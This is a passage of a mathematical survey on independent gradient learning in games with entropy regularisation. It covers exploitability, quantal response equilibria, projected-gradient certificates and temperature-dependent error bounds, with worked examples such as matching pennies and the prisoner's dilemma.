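# Independent gradient learning in games with an entropy bonus: convergence, temperature and exploitability

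## The question: gradient learners, equilibrium and temperature

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The theory of learning in games studies how players might reach an equilibrium if each starts with an arbitrary strategy and adjusts it every round based on the payoffs. Gradient ascent is one of the simplest rules for adjusting a strategy. Each player shifts a little probability towards actions that currently have above-average payoffs and away from those with below-average payoffs.

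Gradient ascent often fails to converge, even in games where each player has only two actions. A common remedy rewards randomness by adding a bonus to each player's payoff, proportional to the entropy of that player's strategy. The weight on this bonus is the temperature, τ. A higher temperature makes learning more stable, but it also moves the point where learning converges, usually away from the equilibrium of the original game. The question is whether players who learn independently in this way reach strategies that nobody can profitably exploit, and how τ affects the time they need and the exploitability that remains.

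Engineers already train game-playing agents in much this way. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work on learning by self-play in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. In that work, regularised policy-gradient methods such as PPO, a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm, match or beat algorithms that game theorists designed for such games.

### Games, equilibrium and exploitability

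A finite game has n players. Player k has mₖ actions and a payoff function uₖ, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. A mixed strategy xₖ is a probability distribution over player k's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. A strategy profile x lists one mixed strategy for each player, and uₖ(x) is player k's expected payoff when all players draw their actions independently. If the other players' strategies are fixed, uₖ(x) is linear in xₖ. Its gradient with respect to xₖ is a list of mₖ numbers, the expected payoffs of player k's actions against those strategies.

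Write x₋ₖ for the strategies of everyone except player k. The most that player k could gain by deviating is

εₖ(x) = max over z of uₖ(z, x₋ₖ) − uₖ(x),

where z runs over all of player k's mixed strategies. A profile is a Nash equilibrium when εₖ(x) is zero for every player. The exploitability ε of a profile is the largest of the εₖ, and a profile whose exploitability is at most some number ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium. NashConv is the sum of the εₖ, and in two-player zero-sum games it also goes by the name of duality gap. NashConv lies between ε and n times ε, so the two measures vanish together, though a figure for one is not a figure for the other.

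Matching pennies illustrates the definitions. Two players, Even and Odd, each show heads or tails. Even wins 1 from Odd if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose Even shows heads with probability 0.6 and Odd with probability 0.7. Even's expected payoff is then 0.08, and Even could raise it to 0.4 by always showing heads, a gain of 0.32. Odd's expected payoff is −0.08, and Odd could raise it to 0.2 by always showing tails, a gain of 0.28. The exploitability is 0.32 and NashConv is 0.60. Both gains are zero only when both players show heads half the time.

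### Why plain gradient play circles

An independent learner updates its strategy from its own payoffs and current strategy, with no access to the other players' payoff functions. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) formalises the two-player case with an oracle that gives each player the exact expected payoff of each of its own actions and nothing else. In matching pennies, Even would receive two expected payoffs per round, one for heads and one for tails.

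Let a be Even's probability of heads minus one half, and b the same for Odd, so that the equilibrium sits at a = b = 0. Against Odd's current strategy, heads earns Even 2b and tails earns −2b. Against Even's, heads earns Odd −2a and tails 2a. A gradient step must keep the probabilities summing to one, so each player uses the projected gradient, which subtracts the average entry from every entry. Here the average is already zero. If both players move at once with step size η, the update is

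a → a + 2ηb, b → b − 2ηa.

Even wants the two actions to match and Odd wants them to differ. When Odd leans towards heads, Even drifts towards heads too. Tails then becomes better for Odd, and Odd's drift towards tails pulls Even back. The players' combined gradient is always at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so with infinitesimally small steps the pair (a, b) moves in a circle around it. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) describes this behaviour for zero-sum games with two actions per player.

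With finite steps, the players spiral away from equilibrium. Squaring and adding the two updates shows that each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 4η². At η = 0.05 the squared distance grows by one per cent a round, so a pair that starts at distance 0.1 reaches distance 0.5, the edge of the strategy space, after about 320 rounds. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, studied a version of gradient play that accumulates payoffs and then projects. They proved that in two-by-two zero-sum games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium, from any start other than the equilibrium, both players mix at the same time in only finitely many rounds. After that, at least one of them is always playing a pure strategy. If the players take turns updating, the outward drift disappears but the cycling remains. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed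 Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that when two players alternate updates on an unbounded strategy space, their distance to equilibrium stays approximately constant.

Over a full circle a and b each average to zero, so the players' average strategies are exactly the equilibrium ones, even though the players never get closer to equilibrium. Singh and colleagues proved more generally that in any two-player game with two actions each, learning with infinitesimal steps makes the players' average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, whether or not their strategies converge. For finite steps, where the strategies spiral outward, Bailey and Piliouras obtained a result for the average strategies themselves by bounding regret, which is the shortfall of a player's total payoff against the best single strategy in hindsight. They showed that regret after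 T rounds grows only like √T, so average regret per round goes to zero. In a zero-sum game, when this holds for both players, their average strategies converge to equilibrium.

So a claim that learners "converge" is incomplete unless it specifies which strategies converge. The last iterate is the players' strategy profile at the final step, the average iterate is the mean of their strategies over all steps, and the best iterate is the least exploitable profile they reach at any step. On the circle of radius r, NashConv is 2|a| + 2|b|, which never falls below 2r, so even the best iterate does not approach equilibrium.

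These criteria can give very different convergence rates. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence...* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights, a rule that reweights actions by an exponential of their accumulated payoffs and counts the latest payoff twice as a forecast of the next. In two-by-two zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, the duality gap of the best iterate falls at least as fast as T^(−1/6). The gap at a randomly chosen step has no guarantee better than 1/log T across these games, and no single rate holds across them for the last iterate.

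For an agent in use, the relevant iterate is the last one, because the agent acts on its current strategy. Averaging the iterates is not always possible either, and Cen and colleagues note that it is infeasible for large machine-learning models.

Two properties, concavity and monotonicity, separate the easy games from the hard ones. A game is concave if each player's payoff is a concave function of that player's own strategy. Every finite game is concave, because each player's payoff is linear in their own mixed strategy. A game is monotone if the joint gradient field v satisfies ⟨v(x) − v(x′), x − x′⟩ ≤ 0 for any two profiles x and x′, which means that following the gradients never pushes two profiles apart. It is strongly monotone if the left side is at most −μ‖x − x′‖² for some μ > 0, in which case following the gradients always brings the profiles closer together.

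Both notions go back to the mathematician J. B. Rosen. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) notes that every monotone game is concave, though the converse is false, and that a concave game on a closed, bounded and convex strategy space always has an equilibrium. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) adds that strong monotonicity makes the equilibrium unique. Matching pennies is exactly on the border of monotonicity because its inner product is zero for every pair of profiles, which corresponds to the players' strategies cycling.

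### The entropy bonus and the quantal response equilibrium

The Shannon entropy of a mixed strategy, S(xₖ) = −Σ xₖₐ ln xₖₐ with the sum running over actions a, is zero for a pure strategy and reaches its maximum, ln mₖ, when all actions are equally likely. The regularised game replaces each player's payoff by

uₖ(x) + τ S(xₖ).

A player can compute the entropy bonus without knowing anything about the other players, so adding it keeps the learning independent. The gradient entry for action a becomes that action's expected payoff minus τ(ln xₖₐ + 1). This entry grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero, which keeps the probability of every action positive.

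At an equilibrium of the regularised game all of player k's gradient entries must be equal, since otherwise shifting probability between two actions would help. Setting them equal and solving for the probabilities gives

xₖₐ = exp(rₖₐ / τ) / Σ exp(rₖⱼ / τ),

where rₖₐ is the expected payoff of action a against the others' strategies and the sum runs over all of player k's actions j. This formula is the softmax, and a profile that satisfies it for every player at once is a quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, in its logit form. The idea is older than its use in machine learning. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, wanted a model of people who choose better actions more often but not infallibly, and who expect the same of others. They proved that such equilibria exist and fitted the model to data from laboratory experiments.

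The temperature τ sets how strongly a player's choice depends on payoffs. As τ goes to infinity, the softmax becomes uniform and the player ignores payoffs. As τ goes to zero, the softmax puts all its weight on the best action, or splits it among the best actions if their payoffs become equal. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in this limit the logit QRE approach a subset of the game's Nash equilibria and, in generic games, select one.

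For intermediate temperatures, the formula leaves some probability on dominated actions, those that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Plain learning can avoid this drawback. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves that, in continuous time, a wide family of payoff-accumulating learners drives the probability of any dominated action to zero. With an entropy bonus, an action that earns d less than another forever keeps e^(−d/τ) times the better action's probability. Maidment and colleagues raise the same objection to pulling neural agents towards uniform play, which favours all actions equally however poor they are.

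In matching pennies, the entropy bonus adds −2ητa to Even's update and −2ητb to Odd's close to the equilibrium, which pulls both players towards it. At η = 0.05, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by one per cent a round without the bonus and shrinks by about one per cent with τ = 0.1. With τ = 0.01 it still grows, because the pull is too weak to offset the overshoot of finite steps. Simultaneous gradient play at a low temperature therefore needs correspondingly small steps.

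### Two things the temperature sets

The phrase "a rate set by the temperature" can refer to either the exploitability that remains after learning has finished or the speed of learning. Lowering the temperature τ reduces the remaining exploitability roughly in proportion, but it also slows learning.

In matching pennies, the QRE is the even split at every temperature. This is also the Nash equilibrium, so the QRE has no exploitability. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) traces the path of QRE as the temperature drops in a less symmetric game, where the QRE can be exploited. The row player receives 2 if both choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and −1 otherwise, and the column player receives the negative of this amount. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose their first action with probability 0.4. The table gives the QRE at three temperatures and its exploitability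 in the original game. The last column gives the number of steps needed to halve an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the QRE, at η = 0.1. The bound comes from a guarantee by Cen and colleagues for their own learning rules, under which this divergence is multiplied by at most 1 − ητ at each step.

| τ | Row: first action | Column: first action | Exploitability | Steps to halve the bound |
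|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.173 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.017 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.0016 | 693 |

Each tenfold cut in temperature reduces exploitability about tenfold and multiplies the number of steps by ten. Exploitability cannot keep growing in proportion to τ, because play becomes uniform as τ goes to infinity, and uniform play has an exploitability of only 0.25 in this game.

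All the exploitability figures refer to the original game, without the bonus. In the regularised game, a QRE has zero exploitability by definition at any temperature, so even a near-random QRE would appear perfect. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* therefore recommends measuring exploitability in the unregularised game.

### The argument in four premises

The hope is that independent learners could choose a temperature to match the exploitability they will accept, run for a time set by that temperature, and then confirm from quantities available to them that they have reached the target. They would check the length of the projected gradient of the regularised game, which is zero exactly at a QRE. Each player can compute their own part of it from their own action payoffs and probabilities. Such a quantity is called a certificate if it provably bounds exploitability from above.

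Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, link this gradient to exploitability. They sum its squared length over all players and minimise the total as a single loss function. Descending that loss requires knowing how each player's gradient changes with the other players' strategies, which depends on everybody's payoffs. Independent learners each climb their own payoff instead, and the definition of the loss does not guarantee that it falls as they do so. The claim about independent learners therefore needs premises about the learning process as well as about the profiles it might reach.

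1. A small regularised projected gradient certifies that a profile is close to a QRE, in the sense that no player can gain much in the regularised game. For concave payoffs, Gemp and colleagues bound each player's possible gain by √2 times the length of that player's projected gradient. The premise would fail if the gradient could be small at a profile from which some player still had a large gain to make.

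2. A QRE at low temperature is nearly a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The premise would fail if the factor multiplying τ were so large, in games with very many actions or decisions, that any temperature low enough to matter was too low to use.

3. Independent learners make the regularised projected gradient small. The premise would fail if, in some games, learners kept cycling or wandering in spite of the bonus.

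4. They do so at a speed fixed by the temperature. The premise would fail if the time needed depended mainly on something else, such as the size of the game or the noise in the payoffs that the learners observe.

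## When a small projected gradient guarantees near-equilibrium play

A small gradient is generally weak evidence of low exploitability, because the gradient only describes how the payoff changes near the current strategy, while exploitability depends on the best strategy a player could switch to, however far away. For example, a payoff with two peaks is flat at the top of the lower peak, but the player could still gain by switching to the higher one. A concave payoff has no lower peaks, which is why Gemp and colleagues could bound each player's possible gain using the length of the projected gradient.

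### The bound and its proof

Write vₖ for the gradient of player k's payoff with respect to player k's own strategy, and Pvₖ for the projected gradient, vₖ minus its average entry. The claim is that

εₖ(x) ≤ √2 ‖Pvₖ‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Let z be any strategy that player k might switch to while the others keep theirs.

A concave function never rises above its tangent plane, so the gain from switching is at most the gain that the gradient predicts:

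uₖ(z, x₋ₖ) − uₖ(x) ≤ ⟨vₖ, z − xₖ⟩.

In a finite game without a bonus the payoff is linear in the player's own strategy, and the two sides are equal.

Subtracting the average from vₖ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The entries of z and of xₖ each sum to one, so the entries of z − xₖ sum to zero. Lowering every entry of vₖ by a constant c lowers the inner product by c times that sum, which is nothing. Hence

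⟨vₖ, z − xₖ⟩ = ⟨Pvₖ, z − xₖ⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Two probability distributions are at most √2 apart, which is the distance between two different pure strategies. The gain from any z, including the best one, is therefore at most √2 ‖Pvₖ‖, which proves the claim.

Without the subtraction, the bound would be useless even in simple games. *Nash Equilibria via Stochastic Eigendecomposition* (Gemp, 2024) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with 1 added to every payoff, which changes nobody's incentives. At the equilibrium each action earns 1 on average, so each player's gradient is (1, 1, 1), with length √3. The projected gradient is zero, as it should be at this equilibrium.

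The proof uses three properties of the game: each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy, the strategy space has a finite diameter, and all strategies satisfy the same linear constraint, here that the probabilities sum to one. The other players enter the proof only through vₖ, so the result holds for any number of players, and the game need not be zero-sum or monotone or have a unique equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues note that the result also extends to non-smooth payoffs, with subgradients replacing the gradient at kinks.

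The bound is this general because it concerns one player's maximisation problem with the other players' strategies held fixed. The payoff must also be concave in the variables the player differentiates with respect to. A payoff that is concave in the action probabilities is usually not concave in the weights of a neural network that produces those probabilities, so a small gradient with respect to the weights does not guarantee near-equilibrium play.

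### How loose the bound is

If a player has two actions and one has a payoff g higher than the other, the projected gradient is (g/2, −g/2) and the bound equals g. The player's true gain from deviating is only g times the probability they give to the worse action. In the matching-pennies example, where Even shows heads with probability 0.6 and Odd with probability 0.7, the bound is 0.8 for Even and 0.4 for Odd, while their true gains are 0.32 and 0.28.

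When a player has many actions, the bound can exceed the range of payoffs. Suppose that 100 of a player's 200 actions pay 1 and the other 100 pay 0. Every entry of the projected gradient is then 1/2 or −1/2, so its length is about 7.1 and the bound is 10, although the player can gain at most 1. A small change to the last step of the proof avoids this. The inner product ⟨vₖ, z − xₖ⟩ is the difference between two weighted averages of the entries of vₖ, so it cannot exceed the largest entry minus the smallest. This spread is at most √2 ‖Pvₖ‖, and in this example it is 1.

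Gemp and colleagues prove that a strategy giving every action positive probability is a best response exactly when its projected gradient is zero, so for such strategies the bound is zero exactly at equilibria. As at a QRE, a player has nothing to gain from moving probability between actions only when the gradient's entries are all equal, and subtracting their average then leaves zero.

### Why it fails near pure equilibria

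At many equilibria some actions have probability zero, and the argument about moving probability fails because there is none to move. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. If each player cooperates with probability δ, each could gain δ by always defecting, so the exploitability is δ. But each player's two gradient entries differ by 1 for every δ, so the bound is 1 even at the equilibrium, where the exploitability is 0.

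Gemp and colleagues trace the failure to what the projected gradient measures. If a player takes one step of size η along it, the player's payoff in a finite game rises by

η ⟨vₖ, Pvₖ⟩ = η ‖Pvₖ‖².

The sum of these gains over the players is NashConv with each best response replaced by a single gradient step. At a pure equilibrium, no player can take that step because it would raise an action's probability above 1, but the formula still includes the gain from it.

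### The repair: an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus makes every equilibrium interior, so the projected gradient is zero there. Entropy is concave in a player's strategy, so payoffs with the bonus are still concave and the same proof applies to the regularised game. If wₖ is player k's regularised gradient, with entry vₖₐ − τ(ln xₖₐ + 1) for action a, then player k can gain at most √2 ‖Pwₖ‖ in the regularised game by changing strategy.

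A further step leads back to the original game. Let z be player k's best response there. The original payoff equals the regularised payoff minus the bonus, so

εₖ(x) = (regularised gain from switching to z) + τ S(xₖ) − τ S(z).

The regularised gain is at most √2 ‖Pwₖ‖. The entropy S(xₖ) is at most ln mₖ, and S(z) is never negative. Therefore

εₖ(x) ≤ τ ln mₖ + √2 ‖Pwₖ‖.

The first term accounts for the player's loss from the entropy bonus, and it remains even when the regularised projected gradient is zero. Replacing ln mₖ with the player's current entropy S(xₖ) gives a slightly tighter bound.

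In the prisoner's dilemma with τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the bonus raises the gradient entry for cooperating, the rare action, by 0.1 × ln(0.9999/0.0001) = 0.921 relative to the entry for defecting. This offsets most of defecting's payoff advantage of 1 and leaves a difference of 0.079. Adding τ ln 2 = 0.069 gives a bound of about 0.15, which is much better than 1 but still far above the true exploitability of 0.0001.

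Gemp and colleagues show that the same repair works in larger examples. In a version of Chicken, a game with both pure and mixed equilibria, the pure equilibria are not minima of the bound at zero temperature but are at slightly higher temperatures. They also built a seven-player game in which all players have the same two actions and use the same probabilities, so a single number describes a profile. A plot of true exploitability against this number dips towards zero at five points. The unregularised bound captures four of these candidate equilibria but misses a pure one at the edge, which the regularised bound recovers.

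The same argument works for any concave bonus with a bounded range, not only Shannon entropy. It gives a bound of the same form, with the range of the bonus in place of τ ln mₖ. Gemp proves such a bound for Tsallis entropy, which uses powers of the probabilities instead of logarithms. He chose Tsallis entropy to turn the equilibrium conditions into polynomial equations that can be solved with standard linear algebra.

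### From one player to all of them

The loss that Gemp and colleagues minimise gives each player's squared length a positive weight. With all weights equal to 1 and the entropy bonus included, it is

L(x) = Σₖ ‖Pwₖ‖².

Summing the individual bounds over n players gives a bound on NashConv, and the sum of n lengths is at most √n times the square root of the sum of their squares. So

NashConv ≤ τ Σₖ ln mₖ + √(2n L).

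Gemp and colleagues use the right-hand side to bound exploitability too, since exploitability never exceeds NashConv. For exploitability alone it is needlessly large. The longest of the n projected gradients is no longer than √L, so if m is the largest number of actions that any player has,

ε ≤ τ ln m + √(2L).

With 100 players, this makes the gradient term ten times smaller and replaces a sum of 100 logarithms by one.

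Independent learners don't need the sum, because each can compute its own ‖Pwₖ‖. If every player's value is below some threshold θ, the exploitability of the profile is at most τ ln m + √2 θ. Each player needs to share only that its value is below θ.

### A one-sided test

The table follows the prisoner's dilemma from an even split to pure defection, with τ = 0.1.

| Probability of cooperating, δ | Exploitability | Bound without bonus | Bound with bonus |
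|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.000045 (the QRE) | 0.000045 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0 (the Nash equilibrium) | 0 | 1 | infinite |

The bound with the entropy bonus is smallest at the quantal response equilibrium. As the players move from there towards the Nash equilibrium, their exploitability keeps falling but the bound rises, because the logarithm of a probability diverges as the probability approaches zero. At the Nash equilibrium, the regularised gradient is infinite.

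A small value of the bound proves that exploitability is low, but when the bound is large, exploitability can be either low or high. Of two profiles, the one with the larger bound may well be less exploitable. This is true even in the regularised game. At δ = 0.00000001, √2 times the length of the regularised projected gradient is 0.84, although a player could gain less than 0.000005 by switching to the best strategy of the regularised game.

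In practice, exploitability often rises and falls with the length of the projected gradient. Gemp and colleagues built smaller games from several well-known games with sequential moves, using six randomly sampled deterministic policies as the actions, and examined the critical points of their loss at τ = 0.1. Points with longer projected gradients tended to be more exploitable. The length is therefore a reasonable guide for a search, but it guarantees near-equilibrium play only when it is small.

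In a game this small, a player who knows the exact payoff of each action doesn't need the bound, because exploitability is just the largest payoff minus the average payoff weighted by the player's own probabilities. The gradient is useful when the best response is hard to find. Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*, study games in which defenders place checkpoints on a city's roads and an attacker chooses a route. The number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network, and computing a best response is NP-hard. They therefore train both sides on sampled play, with a loss whose gradient is zero exactly when all of a player's regularised gradient entries are equal. Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Markov Games*, extend the bound to games played over many states, where finding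 an exact best response requires solving an optimisation problem for each player.

### The tangent residual

The failure at pure equilibria can also be fixed by changing the projection instead of the payoffs. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, project the gradient onto the tangent cone, the set of directions in which a player can move slightly without leaving the strategy space. For a mixed strategy, these are the directions whose entries sum to zero and are nonnegative for every action that has probability zero. The length of the projected gradient is the tangent residual. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) interprets it as the steepest improvement available in a feasible direction.

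If every action has positive probability, the player can move in any direction whose entries sum to zero. Projecting the gradient then subtracts its average, and the tangent residual equals the length of the plain projected gradient. On the boundary the two can differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects can only move towards cooperation, in the direction (−1, 1). The gradient favours defection by 1, so it points the opposite way. The nearest point of the cone is therefore the zero vector, and the tangent residual at this pure equilibrium is zero. A player who always cooperates can move towards defection, so the tangent residual is 1/√2. Multiplying it by √2 gives 1, which is what the player could gain by defecting.

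The tangent residual bounds exploitability by nearly the same proof as before. Projection onto the tangent cone splits the gradient into two parts, t and c, where t is the projection and c is what it removes. When the projection only subtracts an average, the removed part has no effect on any feasible change of strategy. Here c may have an effect, but never a favourable one: ⟨c, z − xₖ⟩ ≤ 0 for every strategy z. Dropping it can only raise the estimate of the gain, so

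⟨vₖ, z − xₖ⟩ ≤ ⟨t, z − xₖ⟩ ≤ √2 ‖t‖.

Cai and Zheng (2023) give the corresponding bound for all players together in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*. NashConv is at most the joint tangent residual times the diameter of the joint strategy space. That diameter is √(2n) for n players with mixed strategies, so at interior profiles the bound matches the one from the summed loss without a bonus. Cai and Zheng state the bound for monotone games, but the proof only needs each player's utility to be concave in that player's own strategy.

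Cai and colleagues introduced the tangent residual to analyse extragradient, a learning rule in which each player takes a trial step, finds the gradient there, and uses it to move from the original position. In monotone games with smooth gradients and small enough steps, the tangent residual never increases between rounds, but the gap function, which equals NashConv in a finite game, can rise. Extragradient learners that have brought their tangent residual below a target can therefore keep learning without losing the guarantee. The measure was non-standard when they proposed it, but *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2024) lists it among the standard ones.

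Its weakness is that the bound jumps at the boundary. At δ = 0.00000001 the prisoner's dilemma is still at an interior profile, so each player's tangent residual is 0.71 and the bound is 1, the same as without the new projection. The bound drops to zero only at δ = 0. A learner that sets negative probabilities to zero can reach that point. Starting from an even split with a step size of 0.05, plain gradient ascent moves 0.025 of probability to defection each round and reaches pure defection after 20 rounds. A learner with an entropy bonus keeps every probability positive, so the new projection never improves its bound.

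### A measure without the jump

An older measure avoids the jump. It is calculated by taking a step of size γ along the gradient, moving to the nearest probability distribution, and dividing the distance between the start and end points by γ. With γ = 1 it is called the natural residual, and Cai and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the tangent residual. In the prisoner's dilemma, a step of size 1 from any δ below a half ends at pure defection, a distance of √2 δ away, so the natural residual shrinks smoothly to zero as the players approach equilibrium.

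Unlike the lengths considered so far, it is also informative when it is large. Call the residual ρ. *Descending Everest, Part III* (2026) proves that γρ² never exceeds the gap, which for a single player in a finite game means

γρ² ≤ εₖ.

A bound in the other direction follows from two short observations. Let p be the distribution where the step ends. Because p is the nearest distribution to the point that the raw step reached, going on from p to any other strategy gains at most √2 ρ. Going from the current strategy to p gains at most γρ ‖Pvₖ‖. Together,

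εₖ ≤ (√2 + γ ‖Pvₖ‖) ρ.

With γ = 1, these limits put the exploitability in the prisoner's dilemma between 2δ² and 3δ. At δ = 0.0001, the upper limit is 0.0003, compared with 0.15 for the bound with the entropy bonus and 1 for the tangent residual.

Both measures need accurate gradients. Subtracting an average is a linear operation, so noise in sampled payoffs cancels whether the player averages the samples before or after projecting. Gemp and colleagues use this to estimate the squared lengths of the projected gradients without bias. Projection onto a cone or onto the set of probability distributions is not linear, so the order can matter. Suppose that Even always shows heads in matching pennies while Odd mixes evenly. Every strategy earns Even zero on average, so the tangent residual is zero. But in any single round, tails would have earned either 2 more than heads or 2 less. Projecting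 each sample onto the tangent cone keeps the rounds in which tails was better and sets the others to zero, so the average of the projected samples suggests a gain of 1. If Even averages 100 rounds before projecting, the expected error falls to about 0.08. Some error remains at any finite number of rounds, because the projection still keeps chance errors in favour of tails and removes those in favour of heads.

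## How much exploitability the temperature leaves

The term τ ln m in the regularised bound is also the usual estimate of how far a QRE is from a Nash equilibrium. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025), for example, uses it. But it is only an upper bound, and at a QRE each player can compute the true error from its own strategy.

### The exact error

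Call the denominator of the softmax formula Z. Taking logarithms of the formula expresses each action's payoff at a QRE in terms of its probability:

rₖₐ = τ ln xₖₐ + τ ln Z.

The best action is also the most probable one. If pₖ is its probability, its payoff is τ ln pₖ + τ ln Z. The player's average payoff is −τ S(xₖ) + τ ln Z. Exploitability is the difference between the two, and Z cancels:

εₖ = τ (ln pₖ + S(xₖ)).

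*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) proves this identity for QRE of any finite game. In the two-by-two game from the first section, at τ = 1, the column player chooses the second action with probability 0.609, and the entropy of that player's strategy is 0.669. The identity gives an exploitability of ln 0.609 + 0.669 = 0.173, which matches the table in that section.

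The identity holds only at a QRE. A player who mixes evenly gets zero from the formula whatever the payoffs, even if one action is far better than the rest. Away from a QRE, the same calculation leaves an extra term for the differences between the regularised gradient entries, which the projected gradient bounds as before:

εₖ(x) ≤ τ (ln pₖ + S(xₖ)) + √2 ‖Pwₖ‖.

This bound is never weaker than the earlier one with τ ln m, and it is exact at a QRE. In the prisoner's dilemma with τ = 0.1, the true exploitability at the QRE is 0.000045. The earlier bound is 0.07 there, and the new bound equals the true value. When each player cooperates with probability 0.0001, the earlier bound is 0.15 and the new one is 0.08.

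### The worst case

Since the error depends only on τ and the player's strategy, maximising it over all strategies gives the largest error that any QRE can have. For a given largest probability p, the entropy is highest when the other m − 1 actions share the rest equally. The error divided by τ is then

f(p) = (1 − p) ln(p(m − 1)/(1 − p)).

The derivative of f is zero when the logarithm equals 1/p. If w stands for (1 − p)/p, this condition becomes w eʷ = (m − 1)/e, and f itself equals w. The Lambert function W is defined by this kind of equation: W(y) is the number w for which w eʷ = y. So the worst case is

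εₖ ≤ τ W((m − 1)/e).

Hussain and colleagues give a longer formula that simplifies to this one. A player reaches the worst case when the best action's payoff exceeds that of every other action by τ(1 + w). With two actions, that is a gap of 1.28τ, and the player chooses the better action 78 per cent of the time. A smaller gap makes mistakes more frequent but reduces the payoff lost in each, and a larger gap does the opposite.

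Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) derived a different bound, τ(W(1/e) + (m − 2)/e), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*. They solved the two-action case exactly and then added τ/e for each further action. The table compares the factors that multiply τ.

| Actions, m | Exact worst case | Usual bound, ln m | Milec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
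| 2 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.30 | 3.22 |
| 100 | 2.63 | 4.61 | 36.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.42 | 6.91 | 367 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.5 | 13.8 | 368,000 |

The linear bound is tighter than the ln m bound for up to six actions, but it soon becomes useless beyond that. Its proof bounds the loss from each additional action as if that action shared probability only with the best one, although all the actions share it. This bound was enough for Milec and colleagues, who needed one that goes to zero as τ does for a proof about computational hardness.

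Having many actions in a one-shot game therefore does little to weaken the second premise, that a low-temperature QRE is nearly a Nash equilibrium. Even with a million actions, the error is at most 10.5τ. The error can be much larger in sequential games. A player with 100 decision points and two actions at each has 2¹⁰⁰ complete plans. If the entropy bonus applies to the distribution over plans, the worst-case error is about 64τ, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of decision points.

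### When the error is exponentially small

The worst case requires payoff gaps of about the same size as τ. In a fixed game, lowering τ can make it much smaller than the gaps, and the exploitability then almost disappears. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the gap is always 1, each player cooperates at the QRE with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)), which is also the exploitability. At τ = 0.1 this is 0.000045, far below both the worst case for two actions, 0.028, and the usual bound, 0.069. Halving τ halves both bounds but cuts the exploitability to 0.000000002.

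Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, proved a general version of this result. Linear programming is the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints, and a player whose opponents keep their strategies fixed faces a problem of this kind. Let Δ be the gap between the best payoff and the next-best one. Once τ is below Δ/(1 + ln m), the error is at most

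Δ m e^(1 − Δ/τ).

Weed also showed that this bound is tight up to a factor of nine when one action is best and all the others are worse by the same amount. With 100 actions and a gap of 1, the error is 0.64 at τ = 0.25 and 0.0045 at τ = 0.1. Because there are so many inferior actions, together they hold most of the probability unless the temperature is low.

The error cannot be zero if some action is inferior, because every action has positive probability at a QRE. Gemp and colleagues show that this probability is greater than e^(−1/τ)/m when payoffs are between 0 and 1.

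In a game, however, the gap can depend on the temperature, because the other players' strategies do. At a QRE, two actions with probabilities p and q differ in payoff by τ ln(p/q). If the QRE approaches a mixed equilibrium as τ falls, the gaps between the actions in the mix shrink in proportion to τ, so they never become large relative to it. In the two-by-two game above, the players' probabilities approach 0.4 and 0.6, and the exploitability approaches τ(ln 0.6 + 0.673) = 0.162τ, so each tenfold cut in temperature reduced it only about tenfold. Hussain and colleagues point out that a QRE in which all players mix evenly, as in matching pennies, is exactly a Nash equilibrium, so its exploitability is zero.

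### Pulling towards a reference policy

Instead of rewarding entropy, a learner can pay a penalty for moving away from a reference policy ρ. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(xₖ‖ρₖ) = Σ xₖₐ ln(xₖₐ/ρₖₐ),

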